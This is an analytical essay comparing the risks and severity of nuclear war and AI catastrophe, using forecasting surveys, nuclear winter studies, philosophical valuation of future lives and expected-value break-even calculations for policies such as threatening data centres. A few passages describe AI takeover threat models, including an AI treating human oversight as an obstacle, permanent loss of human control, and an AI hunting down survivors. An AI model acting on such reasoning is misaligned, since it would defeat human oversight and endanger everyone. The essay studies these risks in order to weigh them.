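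If we assume a constant yearly risk, a probability *p* over *n* years converts to a ten-year probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*n*). The nuclear specialists' 5% over 21 years becomes 1 − 0.95^(10/21), or 2.4%, over ten years.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Ten-year equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | Superforecasters 4%, specialists 8% | 0.5%, 1.1% |
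| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | To 2045 | Superforecasters 1%, specialists 5% | 0.5%, 2.4% |
| Ord, 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 1.0% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, specialists 12% | 0.3%, 1.6% |
| Grace and co-authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.5% |
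| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | Experts: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 0.3%, 1.4% |

The last column is a poor guide to AI risk over the next ten years. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Spreading the 2.13% evenly over the years to 2100 would give about 0.23% by 2030, more than twenty times their forecast for that year.

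Estimates depend as much on how a catastrophe is defined as on the period covered. In a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference, the median expert gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100, a 10% chance that they would kill a billion and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and her co-authors asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others about the same outcome from a failure to control it. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second event is narrower and so can't be more likely.

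The tournament allows the fairest comparison because it used the same death toll and dates for both risks. Its superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. Its specialists thought an AI catastrophe was more likely by then, though the nuclear and AI estimates came from different specialists. Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was much more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030.

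### A disagreement that discussion did not settle

The tournament's specialists gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 9%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction, at 6% and 1%.

The organisers paid participants to share their best arguments over four months, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind. A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The two groups still disagreed, and the organisers found moderate evidence that neither laziness nor misunderstanding was the cause.

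Past accuracy hasn't settled the matter either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both had underestimated AI progress. The 2026 panel's experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so the 2022 estimates were probably too low by the forecasters' own reasoning. Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

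The specialists' figures may be biased too, since people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The tournament also gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and some participants may have stayed close to that number. But not all good forecasters side with the sceptics. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Policymakers have no good reason to discard either camp's figures, and would do better to test a policy against both sets than to average them.

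### From totals to changes

In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, explained why Washington had hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be as serious as anything could be. Policymakers need to estimate this kind of change, in his example ten percentage points. The case for a policy that adds half a percentage point to the risk of nuclear war is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 20%.

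The Carnegie Endowment cites a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured whatever seemed least likely to lead to nuclear war, even if it worked less well. Each camp focused mainly on one risk, either that the missiles would stay or that war would break out.

One way to estimate the added risk of war is to break it into a chain of steps. Suppose a government threatens to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's data centre unless a training run stops. Each figure below is invented and is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

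| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival defies the threat | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| The government carries out the strike | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| The rival answers with force | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| The fighting becomes nuclear | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| **All four steps** | **0.002%** | **0.24%** | **29%** |

The first three middle figures multiply to a 4.8% chance of direct fighting, which already counts as a great-power war. Multiplying by the fourth gives a 0.24% chance of nuclear war. The high estimate is over 14,000 times the low one, although no single step varies by more than a factor of 100.

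To reach either extreme, an analyst would have to err in the same direction on all four estimates. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent and that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product then has a 90% range of about 0.015% to 4%, so the top is still about 270 times the bottom. Two-thirds of the uncertainty, measured as variance on that scale, comes from the last step, and better intelligence about whether the rival would give in would barely narrow the range. Expected-value reasoning requires the average of the distribution, which is about 0.9%. This is well over three times the middle estimate because the few very high possibilities pull the average up.

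The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Someone who thinks the rival sees the data centre as vital will expect both defiance and retaliation. The true spread is therefore closer to the extremes than it would be if the errors were independent.

Real experts disagree even more than these invented ranges suggest. In 2024 the Carnegie researchers ran three workshops at which 36 experts considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate to each successive threshold: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. For one China scenario, the implied chances of reaching the final threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If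 that crisis happened once a second, the wait for all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Some of this spread is meaningless, since nobody can tell a chance of one in ten billion from one in a quadrillion. But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. As a group, they named between five and eight routes to all-out nuclear war as the most likely in each scenario, and most were confident in their own choice.

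There is disagreement about the routes to nuclear war, but the chain of probabilities counts only one. The rival might also mistake strike preparations for the start of a general war and attack first. If that had a 2% chance, and the fighting then had a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, it would add 0.1 percentage points, raising the total from 0.24% to 0.34%. The risk added by the threat is this total minus the risk that the same dispute would have carried without it. If frightened states would otherwise have turned to undeclared sabotage, with a 0.14% chance of nuclear war, the threat adds only 0.2 percentage points.

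The baseline could move much more than that. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, suggests that, at first sight, a burst of AI-driven progress might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Equal odds of each would still raise the expected risk. The nuclear specialists' estimate of 5% by 2045 is about 0.24% a year, which would either fall to about 0.02% or rise to about 2.4%. The average of those two is about 1.2%, five times the present risk. If he is right, a policy that durably slowed AI could lower the risk of war by more than its enforcement raised it.

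### The change in AI risk

The benefit of a policy is the chance that it works multiplied by the risk it would then remove, minus the chance that it backfires multiplied by the risk it would then add. The 2026 panel's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk a successful policy might remove. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, a difference of four percentage points. A policy with a 20% chance of moving the world from the rapid case to the slow one would remove 0.8 points. If it also had a 10% chance of adding two points, for example by driving research into secret projects, the net reduction would be 0.6 points.

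A policy's expected benefit, its chance of success multiplied by the risk it would remove, also varies widely. Someone who accepts the tournament superforecasters' total of 0.73% by 2050 might expect a successful policy to remove half a percentage point of risk. If the policy has a 2% chance of success, its expected benefit is 0.01 points. A 50% chance of removing four points gives an expected benefit of two points, which is 200 times as much.

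Even the four-point difference may overstate what a policy could do. A world where progress turns out slow might be safer for other reasons, such as AI being harder to build than people thought. Chip controls that slow only China would leave much of the world's progress unaffected. In a forecast ending in 2050, a policy that only postponed a catastrophe from 2045 to 2055 would appear to have prevented it. Cotton-Barratt thinks a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive, though he expects a persistent slowdown to help.

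### Asking forecasters about the change

Williams and colleagues asked forecasters directly how various events would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median specialist gave a 10% chance of fighting between China and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 6%. If they knew such fighting would happen, they would multiply their estimates of nuclear catastrophe by 1.8 and 2 respectively, adding about four percentage points to the specialist's 5% and one point to the superforecaster's 1%. Combined with the chain's 4.8% chance of fighting, these answers imply that the threat would add roughly 0.2 points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe using the specialist's figures, or 0.05 points using the superforecaster's.

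That calculation treats the whole increase as an effect of the fighting, but the forecasters did not say it was. They would also learn from news of a clash that relations had become worse than they expected. For policies, the researchers therefore told participants to count only what the policy itself would cause. For example, participants were to count the effect of an arms control treaty's limits on weapons, but not what the treaty might show about how well two governments were already getting along.

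On that basis, the median specialist thought a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster said 0.1 points. For a bundle of six measures, including the network, the median estimates were 2 points among specialists and 0.3 points among superforecasters. An AI policy that added one point of nuclear catastrophe risk would cancel half the reduction the median specialist expected from all six measures.

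None of these surveys covered how a threat to strike data centres, a chip ban or a moratorium would change both risks. A survey that did would have the same people estimate each risk with and without the policy, using the same death-toll threshold and end date for war and AI. The instructions would need to limit the estimates to the policy's causal effects. A government that threatens data centres is probably already frightened, and forecasters might otherwise blame the threat for the danger that prompted it.

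The organisers could also ask about early steps that will resolve within a year or two, such as whether and how China retaliates against a new export rule, and give more weight to the people who get them right. For steps that may never resolve, Williams and colleagues had participants predict the median expert's answer, which can reward careful thinking without waiting for a war. The Carnegie researchers regretted using a different pair of countries at each workshop, because they couldn't compare the results. They suggest collecting forecasts during war games as each side reacts to the other. They also want officials to see the full range of individual estimates behind any consensus figure, and to ask each adviser separately which route to nuclear war seems most likely. Two advisers who both say 1% may be worried about different wars, and a policy that prevents one could leave the other just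 as likely.

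## How bad is a nuclear war compared with an AI catastrophe?

A nuclear war could range from a single warhead exploded over the sea as a warning, which might kill nobody, to the destruction of most of the large cities in the northern hemisphere. AI catastrophes vary at least as much in severity. The comparison also depends on whether a government counts only the people who would die or also the generations who would never be born.

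### Blast, fire and famine

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed roughly 100,000 people. A modern nuclear war could involve hundreds or thousands of warheads, many of them far more powerful. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, sets out four scenarios: a single detonation, an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers, and larger exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads. China has hundreds of warheads, so a war with the United States might be closer to the 400-warhead scenario, unless Russia joined in or the United States used many more of its own.

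Famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities produce black soot, and a hot enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There it blocks sunlight for years, making the land below colder and drier. Scientists call the extreme case a nuclear winter.

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her co-authors estimated how many people would starve. They used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They put those changes into models of four staple crops and of ocean fisheries, then added up the calories left in each country. Their main estimates assume that countries stop trading food, eat their stores in the first year and give people half of the grain that now feeds animals. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives the rest nothing.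 The table shows four of the six cases.

| Weapons used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war in which nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. Temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C, crops yield about 90% fewer calories, and about 80% of the people in the countries studied starve. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026), Robock, Xia and Mian now put the famine deaths in this case at about 6 billion. Skin cancer caused by damage to the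 ozone layer would add few deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates at most 75,000 extra deaths over a century after a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot.

These totals depend heavily on what the survivors do. In the 47-million-tonne case, Xia and her co-authors found that the same harvests could feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world. That is unlikely after a nuclear war, but a complete end to trade is also an extreme assumption. The study leaves out new crops and greenhouses, which would reduce deaths, as well as radioactive fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

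### The argument about soot

Critics have focused on how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but almost all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere, it found much the same climate effects as earlier studies. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about the fires, and *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire.

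Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn, stopped the fire after 40 minutes and left out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume. Another group's results suggest that each side could be right about different cities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found that simulated fires burning 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre had no effect on the global climate. A hundred simultaneous firestorms burning 16 grams per square centimetre cooled the Earth, but the soot blocked sunlight for only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

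The largest case has drawn the most doubt. Participants in an online discussion, *Nuclear winter scepticism*, debated a claim that the standard estimates overstate the soot by a factor of about 191, which would lower the estimate from 150 million tonnes to less than one million. One participant disputed several of the inputs used to calculate that factor. They also disagreed about whether 4,400 warheads is realistic, since Russia and the United States deploy only about 3,000 but have thousands more in storage.

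Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their own interests. His suspicion may be a reason to check their work closely, but it isn't evidence about how cities burn.

The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, left out fallout and mostly avoided ranking the studies. It found that scientists understand the climate much better than they understand urban fires or how societies would respond, and concluded that nobody can yet precisely predict the outcome of any particular war. It also thought that countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in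 2027. For now, a reasonable range for a full exchange is from a few hundred million deaths, if little soot rises and trade continues, to more than 5 billion.

### Could a nuclear war end humanity?

Even 6 billion deaths would leave more than 2 billion people alive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely after a nuclear winter that killed 90% of people, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died. She thought extinction would become more likely than not only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people were left.

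Her main argument is that survivors would be scattered, so every group would have to die out separately. Suppose that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A long global winter would partly undermine that assumption, but its effects would vary from place to place. In Xia's simulations, Australia could still feed itself after the largest war.

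Survivors might also fail to rebuild an industrial civilisation, a possibility Rodriguez left for later work. They would have lost much of the expertise that industry depends on, and earlier generations have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. But they would have books and scrap metal, and some countries would probably still have working governments. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. A participant in another online discussion, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, worried more about permanent totalitarianism than about extinction.

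Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, according to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, and the chance of an existential one at 0.1%. If nearly all of the existential risk comes from full-scale wars, these estimates imply that roughly one such war in fifty would be existential.

### The range for AI

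The least severe AI disasters are contained ones. A faulty system might shut down a power grid and kill hundreds of people before engineers stopped it. Harm could also build up slowly. CISAC compares AI to the slow, spreading disruption of a nuclear winter, and gives the example of disinformation that erodes trust.

Someone could use an AI to help design a pathogen that causes mass death. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which would be about 80 million to 400 million people today. Eighty million is fewer than the direct deaths in three of the four wars in the table, while 400 million is close to the direct deaths in the largest war but far below its famine deaths.

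Permanent loss of control to AI is harder to compare with a war, because it need not kill anyone. People might live comfortably under AI systems they could never overrule, or they might live in misery. Many people alive today would probably prefer the comfortable version to even a limited nuclear war. Someone who cares about the distant future might think the comfortable version worse than the largest nuclear war, if it permanently prevented humanity from achieving most of what it could have.

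The worst case for an AI catastrophe is human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a highly capable AI might treat human oversight as an obstacle, then alter the environment for its own purposes regardless of whether people survived. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of RAND wrote that his team started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers concluded that AI could cause extinction, but that this would be extremely difficult.

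Being dispersed protects people better against a nuclear winter than against an AI. The soot from a nuclear war would clear within about a decade, whereas an AI trying to kill everyone could search for survivors and try again after a failure. Scattered groups would then no longer have independent chances of survival. An AI catastrophe severe enough to kill most people therefore seems more likely than a nuclear war to kill the rest. But most AI disasters may be far less severe than that, and some would be much less bad than a full nuclear war.

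### Counting people who are not yet born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. The surviving 1% could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion more, so killing them too might prevent nearly all of human history. He thought this should also matter to people who care more about art, science and moral progress than about the total amount of happiness. If only people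 alive today count, however, he was wrong, because the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion of them and killing everyone would add only 83 million deaths. Some also object that nobody is worse off for never having been conceived, so the generations that would never exist are not victims.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to propose a rule of thumb. People who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He accepted that other things matter too. He calculated that 10^16 people could live lives of normal length if the Earth supported a billion people for a billion years. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By this rule, a war that killed 5 billion people would be bad mainly because humanity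 might never recover.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that calculations like Bostrom's overlook later dangers. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of existential catastrophe in each century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

If humanity has a 20% risk of losing its future each century, the expected value of that future is only five centuries' worth. Removing one percentage point of risk this century would then be worth a twentieth of a century. If the risk were 0.1% a century, the same reduction would be worth ten centuries, or 200 times as much. People who think humanity faces great danger in every century should therefore put less value on removing any one threat, because another will probably end the future soon anyway.

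The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils" and the risk will fall once humanity has learned to manage dangerous technology. The reply works mathematically. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is again worth ten centuries. But the fall has to be steep and lasting, since a later risk of 1% would reduce those ten centuries to one. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall, such as the settlement of other planets, too weak. AI might provide a better reason if a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from all other dangers. In that case, a policy that stopped dangerous AI without leading to safe AI might only prolong the time of perils.

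### The case without the far future

Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending heavily to prevent catastrophes without settling any of this. They worry that an argument based on all future generations would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it relies on what citizens are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death.

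They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including research on vaccines and AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

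The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. Most of the measures they list avoid threatening anyone, so the result doesn't apply to a policy that raises the risk of war. This kind of cost-benefit analysis treats a death from war and a death from AI alike, so adding 0.1 points to the risk of a war that killed 5 billion people would cost Americans $1.27 trillion before discounting.

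### The ratio of the two losses

The loss from an AI catastrophe divided by the loss from a war is the break-even ratio, which determines how many points of added war risk one point of reduced AI risk is worth. Suppose that AI causes extinction, and that a war kills a share *k* of humanity but has a chance *q* of being as bad as extinction. If the population otherwise recovers after a century, extinction costs 1/*r* centuries of human life at today's population, and the war costs (1 − *q*)*k* + *q*/*r*. The ratio is therefore

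1 / [(1 − *q*)*kr* + *q*]

For people who count only present lives, *r* is 1. A discount rate of 3% a year has almost the same effect, because it reduces the value of anything a century away by about 95%. As *r* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1/*q*, so even someone who counts every possible future generation cannot treat extinction as infinitely worse than a nuclear war. If one full-scale war in fifty is existential, the ratio can't go above 50.

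The table assumes a world population of 8.3 billion. The severe war kills 5 billion people and has a 2% chance of being existential, in line with Ord's figures. The milder war kills 360 million, with no famine, and its 0.2% chance of being existential is a guess. In the last column, AI kills a tenth of humanity and the population recovers within a century. The first row counts only citizens of the countries at war. Nearly all of them die in the severe war, because in Xia's simulations food supplies in the United States, Russia and China fall by about 99%. In the milder war, about one in six dies. For a loss of control that destroyed half the value of every present and future life, the figures in the two extinction columns would be half as large.

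| Who counts | AI extinction against the severe war | AI extinction against the milder war | AI disaster killing a tenth against the severe war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living citizens of the countries at war | about 1 | about 6 | 0.1 |
| Everyone alive today | 1.6 | 22 | 0.16 |
| Future generations too, discounted at 3% a year | 1.7 | 23 | 0.16 |
| All future generations, with a later risk of 20% a century | 7 | 94 | 0.14 |
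| All future generations, with a later risk of 0.1% a century | 49 | 490 | 0.005 |

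## When does expected value favour accepting more war risk?

The break-even ratio compares how bad the two catastrophes would be. To judge a particular policy, a government also needs to know how far the policy would move each probability. Let Δ*a* be the fall in AI risk, Δ*w* the rise in war risk, and *A* and *W* the numbers of people that an AI catastrophe and a war would kill. Someone who reasons by expected value accepts the policy when

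Δ*a* × *A* > Δ*w* × *W*

Suppose a policy cuts the ten-year risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raises the ten-year risk of great-power war from 5% to 6%. Suppose also that the AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and the war would kill 2 billion. The reduction in AI risk saves 0.02 × 8 billion, or 160 million, expected lives, while the added war risk loses 0.01 × 2 billion, or 20 million. Expected value therefore favours the policy, which saves a net 140 million expected lives.

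If the policy lowers AI risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it saves an expected 16 million lives but loses an expected 20 million, so it fails. It breaks even at 0.25 points, a quarter of the 1-point rise in war risk, because the AI catastrophe would kill four times as many people as the war.

By the same threshold, a policy that removes two points of AI risk if it succeeds and none if it fails needs a success rate above 12.5%. titotal guessed that the chance of a nuclear power giving in to an ultimatum is below 1%, which would make the expected gain less than 1.6 million lives. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% would expect to save 80 million. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the ultimatum even if they agreed on how bad each catastrophe would be.

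The war loss should be an average over the wars the policy would add, which may be milder than the wars people usually imagine. Suppose that 0.9 of the added percentage point is the risk of conventional wars that kill a million people each, and 0.1 is the risk of nuclear wars that kill 5 billion. The added risk then amounts to about 5 million expected deaths instead of 20 million, and even the policy that removes only 0.2 points of AI risk saves more lives in expectation than it loses.

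The threshold also depends on whose lives count. For the severe war that kills 5 billion people, the break-even ratio is 1.6 when counting only people alive today, so each added percentage point of war risk requires a fall of about 0.6 points in the risk of extinction from AI. Counting all future generations, and assuming a low risk in later centuries, raises the ratio to 49 and lowers the required fall to 0.02 points. If the AI disaster would kill only a tenth of humanity, the ratio for people alive today is 0.16, and the policy would have to reduce the risk of that disaster by more than six points for each added point of war risk.

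### When both catastrophes could happen

The rule adds up the two risks as if they never overlapped, but a world that a war has destroyed can't be destroyed again by AI. If either catastrophe would end everything and the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

In the example, the policy lowers this total from 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% to 1 − 0.92 × 0.94 = 13.52%. This reduction of 0.98 points is close to the one point obtained by simply adding the changes in the two risks, so the overlap hardly matters. If the policy reduced AI risk by only 0.2 points, the total would rise to about 15.2%.

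The overlap matters much more to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely. If the policy cut AI risk from 90% to 88% and raised war risk from 5% to 6%, the total risk would fall by 1.78 points. AI would have destroyed most of the worlds lost to the added war anyway. This is the strongest mathematical support for titotal's concession that Yudkowsky's proposal might make sense to someone nearly certain of doom. But a threat that failed to stop any training would still add 0.1 points to the total.

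Catastrophes that leave survivors interact differently. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that governments can go wrong by judging such catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date unless society pays to avert them, and each would halve what people can consume. If only one threatened, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. If both threatened, it would give up 40% to avert just one, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already poor. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than twice 40%.

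Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one alone is worthwhile, because society would give up 40% of consumption to do so. After paying to avert one, however, society would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the cost. It therefore does best by averting only one, even though the two are identical.

A government also can't just start with the best project and work down the list. In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society can avert only one, the first is the best choice. Averting all three would be better than averting the first alone, but the best plan is to avert only the second and third.

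Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefit of averting each exceeded the cost, but with moderate aversion to risk, society should avert only five, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call the numbers speculative and measure losses mainly in consumption. They extended the method to mass deaths in *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (2020).

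They consider policies that reduce two dangers at once, but not policies that reduce one danger by raising another. Their main point still applies to threats against data centres, because the value of a threat depends on what else the government is doing. Suppose talks and safety research alone would cut AI risk from 10% to 8.2%, and adding the threat would cut it to 8%. The threat then reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, so it fails the test. A study that compared the threat with doing nothing would attribute the full two-point reduction to the threat.

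### How a war would change the risk from AI

So far the example assumes that a war would not change the survivors' risk from AI. Toby Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, even if it isn't one itself, and great-power war is his leading example. In *The Precipice* he put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of that risk would disappear if we knew the great powers would stay at peace. War therefore accounts for more than one percentage point. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe directly from nuclear war at only 0.1%, which suggests that most of the long-run danger from war comes from what it leads people to do.

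Governments at war might take risks with AI that they would refuse in peacetime. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that a state might rationally accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. A government in that position might deploy a system it had barely tested. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists war among the things that could raise AI risk.

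War might delay advanced AI by destroying chip factories, power stations and data centres. Cotton-Barratt considers whether a nuclear war could even be good for humanity by preventing it from building something worse, but thinks this unlikely. He expects most people and most technology to survive. The surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile, with more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less willingness to be cautious.

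To include these effects, let *a* be the AI risk if there is no war and *b* the chance that AI kills the survivors after one. Expected deaths, in billions, are then

*w*(2 + 6*b*) + (1 − *w*)8*a*

The first part covers a war that kills 2 billion people and leaves 6 billion exposed to AI risk, and the second covers a world at peace. The table shows the net lives saved under three assumptions about *b*.

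| AI risk after a war | Net lives saved if peacetime AI risk falls from 10% to 8% | Net lives saved if it falls from 10% to 9.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, because the war ends advanced AI | 138 million | 3 million |
| The same as without a war | 140 million | −2 million |
| 50%, because survivors rush to build it | 108 million | −27 million |

The larger reduction in AI risk is enough to favour accepting more war risk in every row. The smaller one is enough only if a war would leave the survivors with an AI risk below about 5%, roughly half the peacetime level. Losing Taiwan's chip factories could delay AI for years, but people would still know how to build chips and train models. A limited war might cause great harm without lowering AI risk, since it could leave the AI laboratories intact and put them under military command.

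### Risks that build up and risks run once

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. Nuclear war is a state risk while rival countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes, according to the reference entry *state vs step risk*.

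Delay can reduce the step risk from AI by giving researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risks. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the chance over ten more years is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. If a war would kill 2 billion people, that amounts to 98 million expected deaths. A ten-year delay would have to cut AI risk by more than 1.2 percentage points to offset them.

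McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research might reduce that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, a ten-year delay would reduce it by ten points, which would be well worth the risk of war during that time. He thinks a delay stops being worthwhile when another year adds more existential risk from other sources than it removes from AI.

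But the 4.9% counts against delay only if advanced AI would have ended the danger of nuclear war. If the rivals and their arsenals would remain, the yearly risk is the same with or without the delay. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate the other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts instead that very rapid technological progress will significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though some of the new technology would also help with defence. If AI has a one-in-four chance of ending the danger of war and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the expected number of deaths from the ten-year delay falls from 98 million to about 25 million.

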